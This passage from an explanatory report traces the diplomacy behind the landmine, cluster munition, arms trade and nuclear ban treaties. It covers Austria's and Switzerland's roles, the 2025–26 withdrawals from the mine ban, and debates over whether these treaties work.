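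The General Assembly backed a ban on anti-personnel landmines on 10 December 1996, by 155 votes to none with 10 abstentions, in a resolution that called for a binding agreement as soon as possible. As with Austria's later resolutions on autonomous weapons, voting in favour was easier than accepting an obligation. A year later 122 states signed the treaty, 33 fewer than had voted for the resolution.

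### Austria's draft and the core group

Austria's delegation took a draft treaty to Ottawa and mentioned it in its remarks, but did not formally circulate it. According to a Bulgarian government account, the draft went out worldwide in November 1996 with only minor changes. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland formed a core group to support the process. They promoted regional meetings to win over more governments, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website.

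Austria hosted governments in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997 to discuss its draft treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that about half of the 34 opening statements supported a total ban, most of them from Latin American, African and Asian countries. Many governments opposed the draft's verification system and disagreed over how quickly states should destroy their mines. Austria had to rewrite the draft before the next conference, in Brussels that June. There, 97 of the 154 participating countries signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*.

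Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, writes that the Austrian draft "ultimately formed the basis" of the convention. The draft is much better evidence of influence than a borrowed phrase, since other governments spent most of a year amending Austria's text. Austria did not get everything it wanted. The final treaty has no routine inspections and relies on annual reports and fact-finding missions that a majority of the parties can send.

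### Why the exceptions failed in Oslo

The United States joined the process only on 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, as Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, reported. It brought five amendments and insisted on all of them as the price of its signature, according to the Institute for Policy Studies. They included

- an exception for Korea;
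- a waiver for "mixed" systems, in which anti-personnel mines stop soldiers from removing anti-tank mines by hand;
- an optional delay of nine years;
- a clause allowing states to opt out.

Washington cared most about an exception for Korea. In the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), the administration cited its 37,000 troops there and said it aimed to have alternatives to the mines by 2006.

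In the CCW, the United States could have withheld its consent until it got an exception. The Oslo rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so it needed that majority to support the exception. If 90 states voted, for example, 31 could defeat an amendment. African states made up about a third of the participants, and the Acronym Institute reported that they could together deny any American exception a two-thirds majority. Some of them, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the countries worst affected by mines. The core group had organised the process, but it needed the African states' support to protect the text.

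The American delegation gave up the permanent exception for Korea and asked to keep mines there for nine years instead. It then asked for a 24-hour pause to look for support and found too little, as RFE/RL (1997) reported from Oslo. Delegates approved the draft on 17 September and formally adopted it the next day. President Clinton said in a statement published by the White House (1997) that he could not "in good conscience add America's name", citing the country's "unique responsibilities" for security around the world. Axworthy said the ban's supporters "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association.

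Refusing the exception kept the United States, the world's strongest military power, out of the treaty. But other governments with tense borders could have asked for the same treatment, and a ban that exempted them all would have applied mainly to countries with little use for mines. The refusal may have kept some of these governments out for a time. Poland did not ratify until December 2012 and Finland joined that same year, but both have since left.

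According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017) website, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. It entered into force on 1 March 1999. Parties may never "under any circumstances" use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear it. They may not attach reservations to the treaty.

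### Norway repeats the method for cluster munitions

Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Many of the small bombs, or submunitions, failed to explode and, like mines, kept killing people after the ceasefire. That November the CCW parties again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited governments to Oslo, where 46 of the 49 states present agreed on 23 February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They promised to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", which left open whether some types would remain lawful.

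The core group for the cluster munitions treaty consisted of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. Four of the seven had also belonged to the landmine core group. They took turns hosting conferences, in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and finally Dublin. Governments had to endorse a declaration in Wellington before they could take full part in the Dublin negotiations, so states that rejected the aim of a ban could attend only as observers. The Dublin rules also allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

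More than 100 states adopted the convention in Dublin on 30 May 2008 without needing that vote. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but had agreed two days earlier to give them up. As with landmines, its change of position made it easier for other American allies to accept a strict text. The convention entered into force on 1 August 2010.

The Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions were less strict about exceptions than the Oslo negotiations on landmines had been. The convention's definition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. This exempted some sensor-equipped artillery shells. Supporters could argue that these shells do not scatter dozens of unreliable bombs over an area, which was the harm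 the treaty addressed, but the exemption also suited the European armies that owned them.

### Fighting alongside states outside the treaty

Several NATO members would not join a treaty that might expose their soldiers to prosecution for working with American forces. The United States did not attend the Dublin negotiations, but its practices still shaped the text through its allies' concern. Christine Schraner, a Swiss diplomat, led the informal talks on the problem, and these produced Article 21.

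Suppose a Norwegian officer in a joint headquarters asks for air support, and an American commander decides to use cluster bombs. Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows parties to join operations with non-parties that might use the weapon, so Norway has not broken the convention by taking part. But the officer may not use a cluster munition, or expressly ask for one when the choice of munition is exclusively Norway's. Norway must also inform the United States of Norway's obligations under the convention and do its best to discourage the use of the weapon.

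Critics regard the article as a loophole because it lets a party help plan an operation in which it knows an ally will probably use cluster munitions. Defenders answer that Britain, Germany and Canada might not have joined without it. Nobody can test that claim, but all three governments had insisted on protection for joint operations. The negotiators accepted a compromise for allies of the United States that they would probably have refused to make for the United States itself.

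### Switzerland's caution

Switzerland had helped lead the campaign against landmines but was not in the core group on cluster munitions. Its army had artillery shells filled with submunitions, and during the negotiations Switzerland favoured exempting more reliable types and allowing a transition period. Its later position on autonomous weapons reflected similar reasoning.

Evidence from Lebanon weakened the case for exempting types of cluster munitions considered reliable. Manufacturers had said that submunitions with self-destruct fuses would fail about once in a hundred times, but they failed closer to once in ten. Tests on a firing range had not predicted how often they would fail on soft ground and among trees.

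Switzerland signed the convention in December 2008, ratified it in 2012 and finished destroying its stocks in 2019, ahead of the deadline. The Swiss army gave up far more to support this ban than it does under the country's present position on autonomous weapons, because it had to part with ammunition it already owned. Switzerland probably had little influence on the strict text, but it made a real concession by accepting it.

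### The attempt at a weaker protocol in 2011

The large producers had stayed in the CCW, and from 2008 its members negotiated a protocol on cluster munitions. The draft before the Review Conference of November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that met certain technical conditions, and would have had up to twelve years to phase out others. The United States strongly supported the draft and argued that it would cover most of the world's stocks, which the 2008 convention did not cover. The United States by itself would have had to stop using more than two million older munitions.

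Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition to the draft protocol. They objected that it would legitimise weapons that more than 100 states had just agreed to ban, and that a government under pressure to join the convention could cite the weaker protocol instead. Costa Rica read out a joint statement from about 50 countries rejecting the draft, which failed for lack of consensus.

This time the consensus rule helped the small states, because they already had their treaty and could accept talks ending without an agreement. The effect of their refusal is hard to measure. The draft might have removed millions of old submunitions from American and Russian depots, or it might have led several signatories of the convention to settle for weaker rules.

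### What the treaties achieved

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Oslo, September 1997 | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed by parties | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, containing 179 million submunitions |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other explosive remnants | 1,063 |
| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

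The clearest result is that states have destroyed their stocks, since armies cannot lay mines they no longer have. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states had finished doing so. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still had stockpiled mines. Global Rift reports that 32 parties have cleared all known minefields on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026.

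The casualty figures are harder to interpret. Researchers for the ICBL recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013, but the number was back up to 19 a day in 2025. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020 and 10 per cent above that of 2024. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims.

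Most of this increase was in countries that have not joined the treaty. Two of them, Myanmar and Syria, accounted for just over half of the 2025 casualties, based on figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents lay mines. In Syria, casualties rose by more than half as people returned to land contaminated by earlier fighting. Improvised mines, which armed groups make themselves, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type of device. A treaty among governments does little to restrain these groups, although the ICBL asks them to respect the ban.

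Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to the treaty since 2008. It lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which is a party, as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports 1,063 casualties in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and leftover submunitions caused 117.

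### States that never joined

The United States followed much of the mine treaty for years without joining it. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. In 2014 the Obama administration adopted the treaty's main prohibitions as policy everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *US announces important new landmines policy*. The United States was also the largest funder of mine clearance.

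It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. In these years American forces mostly fought wars in which they had little need for minefields, and the US had already banned mine exports in 1992, before the treaty.

A policy is easier to change than a treaty obligation. In late 2024 President Biden sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines as a "limited exception". On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American use and let commanders decide where to lay self-deactivating mines. Abramson notes that the treaty bans self-deactivating mines too.

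Russia, China and India never gave up the right to make anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries once made them. The 2025 Monitor still listed 12 possible producers, but found only four that seemed to be actively producing or developing them: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea.

Restraint over cluster munitions has weakened as well. Human Rights Watch found evidence of production in nine countries, including Poland, Romania, China and Israel. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make them for the United States. Handicap International also cites signs that North Korea has supplied them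 to Russia.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty. Its withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025 (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). At the start of that year, every EU member belonged to the mine treaty (Amnesty International, *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe*). In March, Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland announced that they intended to leave it, and Finland did the same in April.

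A state leaves the mine treaty by giving notice and waiting six months. The three Baltic states left in late December 2025. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025, according to its foreign ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, and left on 10 January 2026. Poland left on 20 February 2026.

All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all cited the threat from Russia. Poland argued in its notice, reproduced in *Poland* (United Nations, 2025), that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". President Alexander Stubb of Finland stressed his country's long border with Russia, which never joined the treaty. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* says that Finland will store its mines and not lay them in peacetime.

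The military argument for mines is that they let a smaller army slow an invader and steer its troops towards places where defenders can hit them. The day before Poland's withdrawal took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). By November 2026 Poland and Finland planned to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

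Norway also has a land border with Russia but has stayed in the treaty. It helped lead the campaigns for both bans, so leaving would do it more political harm than it did Poland. Its border is also short, remote and easier to defend without mines than Finland's. Still, its decision shows that a NATO member next to Russia can judge the weapon unnecessary.

The remaining parties responded mildly at their December 2025 meeting, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. Some delegations had sympathised with the departing states' security concerns, and the treaty gave the others no way to stop the withdrawals.

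### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under Article 20 a withdrawal by a state engaged in an armed conflict does not take effect until the conflict ends. The negotiators in Oslo wanted the ban to hold in war, when armies are most tempted to break it, and had rejected the opt-out clause the United States requested.

In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) calls this unlawful, and several governments sent objections to the UN. At a meeting in December that Ukraine did not attend, the other parties stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

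Researchers had seen growing signs since 2024 that Ukraine was using anti-personnel mines, and the 2026 Landmine Monitor lists it as a user. This puts Ukraine in breach of the Mine Ban Treaty. Russia has used these mines on a vast scale since 2022 without breaching the treaty, because it never joined, although the amended CCW protocol of 1996 does bind it. Ukraine's use of cluster munitions does not breach the Convention on Cluster Munitions, because Ukraine never joined that convention.

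### Is the ban on mines failing?

The pessimistic case starts with the five states that withdrew from the mine ban treaty within two months of each other. They were among the parties most exposed to a land war, and a ban on mines matters most to countries that expect to fight one. Many of the remaining 162 parties have no enemy at their border, so their compliance is a weak test of the rule. According to Abramson, this was the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Three of the five states plan to produce mines again. In September 2025, the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) warned of a "domino effect" beginning with Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention.

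The ICRC emphasises that a "near-universal rejection" of the weapon remains. More than four-fifths of the world's states are still parties. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon, which has an enemy at its border, joined in May 2026. The departing governments also behaved as if the rule mattered. They gave notice, waited six months and explained themselves, and Poland expressed "deep regret" and promised to limit harm to civilians. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, such explanations are a sign that the norm still exists.

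But that test measures reputation more than conduct, since a country can regret its decision and still lay a million mines. People who live near the Polish border will care less about the explanation than about whether the army fences the minefields and clears them afterwards.

The evidence from cluster munitions does not show whether Gabelnick's fear was exaggerated. No other state has followed Lithuania out of that convention, but Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it and so could not leave. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, which is welcome but does little to test the ban.

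Both bans still hold for most of their members, but the mine ban has lost much of its force along NATO's border with Russia. Whether it weakens further probably depends on what other states with dangerous neighbours do. If the members among them stay in, the five withdrawals may look like a response to one war. If South Korea or India, which never joined, cites the withdrawals to justify laying more mines, the treaty will also have lost influence outside its membership, where that influence always depended on the weapon's bad reputation.

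## The arms trade treaty and the nuclear ban treaty: majority votes at the UN

Unlike the mine and cluster munition bans, the treaties on the arms trade and nuclear weapons went through the UN General Assembly. The major arms exporters took part in negotiating the Arms Trade Treaty, where they could have blocked an agreement. When three governments blocked the treaty at its final conference, the Assembly adopted the finished text by majority vote soon afterwards, in April 2013. In December 2016 the Assembly opened negotiations on a nuclear ban under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The nuclear-armed states, which could not have blocked a treaty under those rules, stayed away.

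### From Arias's code of conduct to the 2006 resolution

Óscar Arias won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1987, while he was president of Costa Rica, for a plan to end the civil wars in Central America, which foreign weapons had helped to prolong. In 1997 he and other peace laureates presented a code of conduct in New York that would have denied arms to governments that abused human rights or broke the law of war. Governments did not adopt it, but lawyers and campaigners reworked it into a draft treaty. In 2003 Amnesty International, Oxfam and a network of groups working on small arms launched the Control Arms campaign to promote such a treaty.

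Arias returned to the presidency in May 2006. That autumn Costa Rica, Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom wrote a General Assembly resolution called "Towards an arms trade treaty". It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and to set up a group of experts. The Assembly adopted it in December by 153 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Russia, China and India abstained.

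Costa Rica had no arms industry to protect, and Arias gave the proposal a well-known advocate. Britain, a leading exporter, probably mattered more in persuading other exporters to take it seriously. British arms companies already worked under export controls and stood to gain if foreign competitors had to as well.

### Three objections in March 2013

The United States changed its position in 2009, under President Obama, on the condition that the negotiating conference work by consensus. The Assembly accepted this condition. The first conference, in July 2012, ran out of time after the American delegation asked on the last day for longer to consider the text. The Assembly then scheduled a final conference in New York for 18 to 28 March 2013.

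On the last day, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the draft. Syria complained that it did not ban supplies to armed groups, such as the rebels Syria was then fighting. North Korea said the draft favoured exporters over importers. All three also had an obvious interest in blocking the treaty. Iran and North Korea were under UN arms embargoes, as VOA's *UN Passes Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) notes, and Syria was attacking its own population. Amnesty International's *UN puts human rights at heart of historic Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) called the objections a "cynical move".

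Mexico suggested that the conference adopt the text anyway, because the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Russia refused. Kenya, speaking for a group of supporters, then asked for the text to go to the Assembly. The supporters could move quickly because the resolution that called the conference required its president to report back as soon as possible after it ended.

On 2 April, five days after the failure, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly approves global arms trade treaty* (2013). The same three governments voted against it. MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013) lists China, Russia and India among those abstaining. DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) reported that the treaty easily won the two-thirds approval it needed.

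### What the exporters had already obtained

The Assembly voted on the conference's text unchanged. The three objectors therefore got no concessions, but all the other states kept the ones they had won. These states included the large exporters, which had been able to veto the text during years of bargaining.

The arms trade treaty covers eight categories of conventional weapon, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. It prohibits a transfer if the exporting government knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases the government has to assess the risk and decide for itself whether to allow the transfer.

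Suppose a government is considering selling artillery to an ally fighting rebels. If it knows the ally will deliberately shell civilians, the arms trade treaty requires it to refuse. If it only suspects this, it must assess whether the guns could be used for serious violations of international humanitarian or human rights law, and whether safeguards such as assurances from the buyer would reduce the danger. It must refuse if an "overriding" risk remains. Many states wanted "substantial" instead, but the United States insisted on "overriding". A government can read that word as permission to sell if it thinks the security benefits outweigh the likely abuse.

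The United States also kept ammunition off the main list. Exporters have to assess ammunition sales but need not include them in their annual reports. China had wanted to leave out weapons given as gifts, and the text does not mention them. In a statement carried by VOA, Secretary of State John Kerry could therefore describe the treaty as "protecting the sovereign right of states to conduct legitimate arms trade".

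So the vote overcame the objections of three isolated governments, not of the major powers, which had already accepted the text or decided not to fight it. If the United States had objected instead in March 2013, the sponsors could still have won a vote in April, but the treaty would have been much less useful.

### From humanitarian conferences to the Austrian pledge

Nuclear weapons were a harder problem because the states that had them did not want a ban in any wording. The main existing agreement is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). It obliges its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline.

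A group of governments without nuclear weapons shifted the debate on those weapons from deterrence to the effects of an explosion. Norway hosted a conference on these effects in Oslo in March 2013, followed by Mexico in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria in Vienna that December. Doctors, climate scientists and relief agencies explained that no country could treat the burn victims of even one explosion over a city, and that smoke from a regional nuclear war could damage harvests on other continents. A country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy would still suffer, so it had a reasonable claim to take part in decisions about these weapons.

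Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna, where the United States and Britain came for the first time. A negotiated final document acceptable to them would have been weak, so Austria instead issued a national pledge to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons", and invited governments to endorse it. By Austria's count, 127 did. The pledge did not mention a treaty, which made it easier to endorse, but it implied one, since a new legal prohibition would fill the gap.

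### The mandate of 2016

The General Assembly then set up a working group open to all states, which met in Geneva in 2016. The nuclear-armed states did not attend. The group's August report to the Assembly, *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (United Nations, 2016), recorded majority support for a negotiating conference in 2017. The group had hoped to agree on the report without a vote, but Australia asked for one.

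Some of the report's suggestions went further than a simple ban. The legal scholar Dan Joyner wrote in *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (Arms Control Law, 2016) that he had expected a general prohibition first and a later agreement on how to destroy the weapons and verify their destruction. States without nuclear weapons could complete the prohibition by themselves, but they could do little about the later agreement because they had no weapons to destroy.

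Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the resolution that opened negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. It passed the First Committee on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full General Assembly that December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. In the committee, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, as did Switzerland. North Korea voted in favour but did not attend the negotiations.

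### Costa Rica in the chair

Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, presided over the conference that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty. It met in New York for a week in March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July. She listened to general positions in March, published a full draft on 22 May and revised it during the second session.

She had an easier task than a chair who works under the consensus rule, because nearly every delegation wanted a treaty and a government with an unusual demand could not block the others. Her first draft did not ban threats to use nuclear weapons, because some delegations thought existing law already covered them. Many others wanted the ban stated, and the final text includes it. The treaty does not include proposals to explicitly prohibit the transit of nuclear weapons.

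The conference adopted the text on 7 July by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020).

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) prohibits developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Parties may not let another country station them on their territory or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms, but it must then take its weapons off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a "legally binding, time-bound plan" for destroying them (treaty text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The treaty leaves the choice of an authority to verify this for later, so Joyner's second step is still mostly unwritten.

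The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the nuclear ban treaty negotiations, largely because its parliament had called for it in an April 2016 motion, according to Chatham House. The Dutch government then voted against the treaty, which conflicts with NATO's nuclear policy. American nuclear bombs are also widely believed to be stored at a Dutch air base.

### Why Switzerland voted yes and did not sign

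Switzerland took an active part in negotiating the nuclear ban treaty and was one of the 122 states that voted to adopt it. The vote did not commit Switzerland to join. Voting yes was consistent with its policy, since it supported the treaty's aim and had long considered it almost impossible to use nuclear weapons lawfully. It also issued a statement on its doubts. It had wanted stricter rules for inspecting civilian nuclear programmes and a clearer relationship between the new treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

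On 15 August 2018, the Swiss Federal Council decided not to sign the nuclear ban treaty "at this juncture" (*The Federal Council decides not to sign the Treaty*, 2018). Later that year, parliament passed a motion instructing the government to sign and ratify it. The government postponed the question in 2019 and confirmed its refusal on 27 March 2024.

The fullest account of its reasons is the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Update on the report of the working group* (2024). Its authors, officials from several ministries, found that international law and humanitarian policy favoured joining. Neutrality spoke "neither for nor against", and the economic effects would be small. They advised against joining for other reasons:

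- Membership would complicate cooperation with NATO and neighbouring countries, which had become more important since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- Switzerland wants to mediate between states with and without nuclear weapons, and both sides have to trust it.
- The treaty would not advance disarmament as long as no nuclear-armed state joined.
- Only democracies would feel public pressure to justify their arsenals, while Russia or China could ignore it.

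Forster (2024), in *Ban nuclear weapons?*, also links the refusal to Switzerland's closer ties with NATO.

The working group's own evidence weakens the first of these reasons. Austria and Ireland, both members of NATO's partnership programme, had joined the treaty, and Swiss officials concluded from talks with them that their cooperation with the alliance had not suffered. The group added that not all partners want the same level of cooperation. That is a fair point, because Switzerland hoped to do more with NATO than before, but the fear is still based on what partners might do in future.

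The government's reasoning also changed, though its decision did not. In 2018 one of its main worries was that the new treaty would undermine the NPT. By 2024 the working group acknowledged that this had not happened, and security had become the decisive objection. The opinion of Western partners probably counted heavily throughout.

Swiss voters will have the final say on whether Switzerland joins the nuclear ban treaty. In December 2025 campaigners handed in a popular initiative that would write accession into the constitution. Swissinfo reported more than 135,000 signatures, of which the government counted 105,674 as valid. A poll in the campaigners' press kit, GSoA's *Einreichung der Volksinitiative für den Beitritt der Schweiz zum UNO-Atomwaffenverbotsvertrag* (2025), found 72 per cent support for the treaty, though voters had not yet heard much of the opposing campaign.

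On 1 April 2026 the government recommended rejecting the initiative and offered no counter-proposal. The Swiss Federal Council's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Initiative* (2026) calls accession "a purely symbolic act" that could even harm Swiss security. The government also objected that a constitutional article would leave later governments less freedom. Switzerland attends conferences of the treaty's parties as an observer.

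### Pressure from the nuclear-armed states

The Swiss working group wrote that partners had "repeatedly and strongly signalled" their opposition to Swiss membership. The United States sent its allies similar objections in writing.

About a week before the First Committee vote of October 2016, the United States sent a document to other NATO members. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which led the movement for the treaty, quotes it in *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016). The United States asked its allies to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay out of any negotiations that followed. According to ICAN, every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no. Most would probably have done so without the request, since their security relies on American nuclear weapons. The French foreign ministry also wrote to French members of the European Parliament,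 asking them to oppose a resolution in favour of the talks.

In its document, the United States warned that a ban could affect countries that did not join it, even before it entered into force. It worried that an ally that promised never to assist with nuclear weapons might have to stop hosting bombs or helping to plan their use.

In October 2020, when the nuclear ban treaty had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to governments that had already joined. The letter, obtained by the Associated Press, told them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. It said that the five original nuclear powers and NATO stood united against the treaty's possible consequences. The Arms Control Association's *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force* reports that a paper listing American concerns accompanied the letter.

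None of the states that had ratified the nuclear ban treaty withdrew. The fiftieth ratification came on 24 October 2020, according to Chatham House (2021), and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. The pressure against the treaty worked better on countries that risked losing security ties. Chatham House found that NATO partners that stayed out often cited their security and their cooperation with the alliance. Sweden, which negotiated and voted for the treaty, decided in 2019 not to join for that reason, and has since become a NATO member.

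### Members and effects

| | Arms Trade Treaty | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the Assembly did | Adopted the text after consensus failed | Opened the negotiations |
| Rule at the negotiating conference | Consensus | Two-thirds majority |
| Vote on the text | 154–3–23 | 122–1–1 |
| Main suppliers or owners | Negotiated; some have joined | Stayed away; none has joined |
| Parties | More than 110 | 75 |
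| Main obligation | Assess exports and refuse the worst | Give up the weapon entirely |

The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014. Britain, France and Germany are parties, and China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and President Trump withdrew American support in 2019. Russia and India have not joined.

The treaty's effect on exports is hard to measure, partly because it does not aim to reduce the arms trade as a whole. Britain and France kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during its air campaign in Yemen, despite extensive evidence of unlawful strikes. But in February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied on the treaty and similar European Union rules when it ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision was the government's to make, but told it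 to reassess the export licence. Both courts might have reached the same rulings under the EU rules alone.

The nuclear ban treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these are just over half of the world's countries. But at least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the text have not become parties. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the states absent from the treaty: all nine nuclear-armed states, the members of NATO, South Korea, Australia and Japan.

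The parties have made more progress on matters they control. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the conference agreed to establish an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to provide long-term money.

The nuclear ban treaty's effects on trade and finance look small. Swiss law already bans most support for nuclear weapons but makes exceptions for the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. If Switzerland joined the treaty, the working group expected that Swiss companies could no longer sell those states machines for enriching uranium for weapons. They could still supply electronics for aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, because the link to the weapon is too weak. Joining would also end Swiss financing of the five states' weapons programmes.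 Some investors have withdrawn from nuclear weapons makers without being legally required to. The large Dutch pension fund ABP announced in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in these companies, citing changes in society. But Norway's state fund had excluded such companies years before the treaty.

The Swiss working group found that the nuclear ban treaty had had no effect on disarmament by 2024. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and the world's stock of more than 12,000 warheads is expected to grow.

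### Is a treaty without the weapon's owners empty?

Opponents argue that a treaty can only disarm the states that join it. Every state that has joined the TPNW had already renounced nuclear weapons, mostly under the NPT, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. New Paradigms Forum's *Responding to the “Ban”*, by an American official under the first Trump administration, acknowledged a duty to pursue effective disarmament measures but denied any duty to negotiate ineffective ones, and argued that a ban could even make the world less stable. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Nuclear disarmament remains a priority for Switzerland* makes a milder version of the argument, attributing the treaty's limited impact partly to the nuclear-armed states' absence from the negotiations.

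Supporters reply that the treaty is meant to change what people consider acceptable, which takes time. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT* that a ban could further delegitimise the possession and use of nuclear weapons. If voters, banks and officials come to see nuclear weapons as they see chemical weapons, governments will find it harder to pay for new ones or threaten to use them. Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, expected pressure on the nuclear-armed states to grow once the treaty was in force.

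The nuclear ban treaty may have influenced states outside it. In June 2022 its parties met in Vienna and condemned all nuclear threats. In November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, the United States and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". However, Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine all year, which explains the G20's declaration at least as well as the treaty does.

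Campaigners also cite the American lobbying as evidence that the treaty matters. The 2016 document suggests that the United States was worried about losing its allies' cooperation, and the treaty would have real consequences if one of them joined. Membership by a country such as the Netherlands, Norway or Japan would therefore be a better test of the treaty than another signature from a state in a nuclear-weapon-free region. So far no country under American nuclear protection has joined, and Finland and Sweden have moved closer to that protection by joining NATO.

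Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's own parties, in their declaration of 4 December 2026, rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but expressed alarm that governments increasingly rely on it. Supporters can reasonably argue that five years is too short to judge the treaty, and the Swiss working group agrees that disarmament norms take years or decades to have an effect. But this also means the supporters' claim cannot yet be tested, and for now more evidence supports the opponents' view of the treaty than the supporters' hopes.

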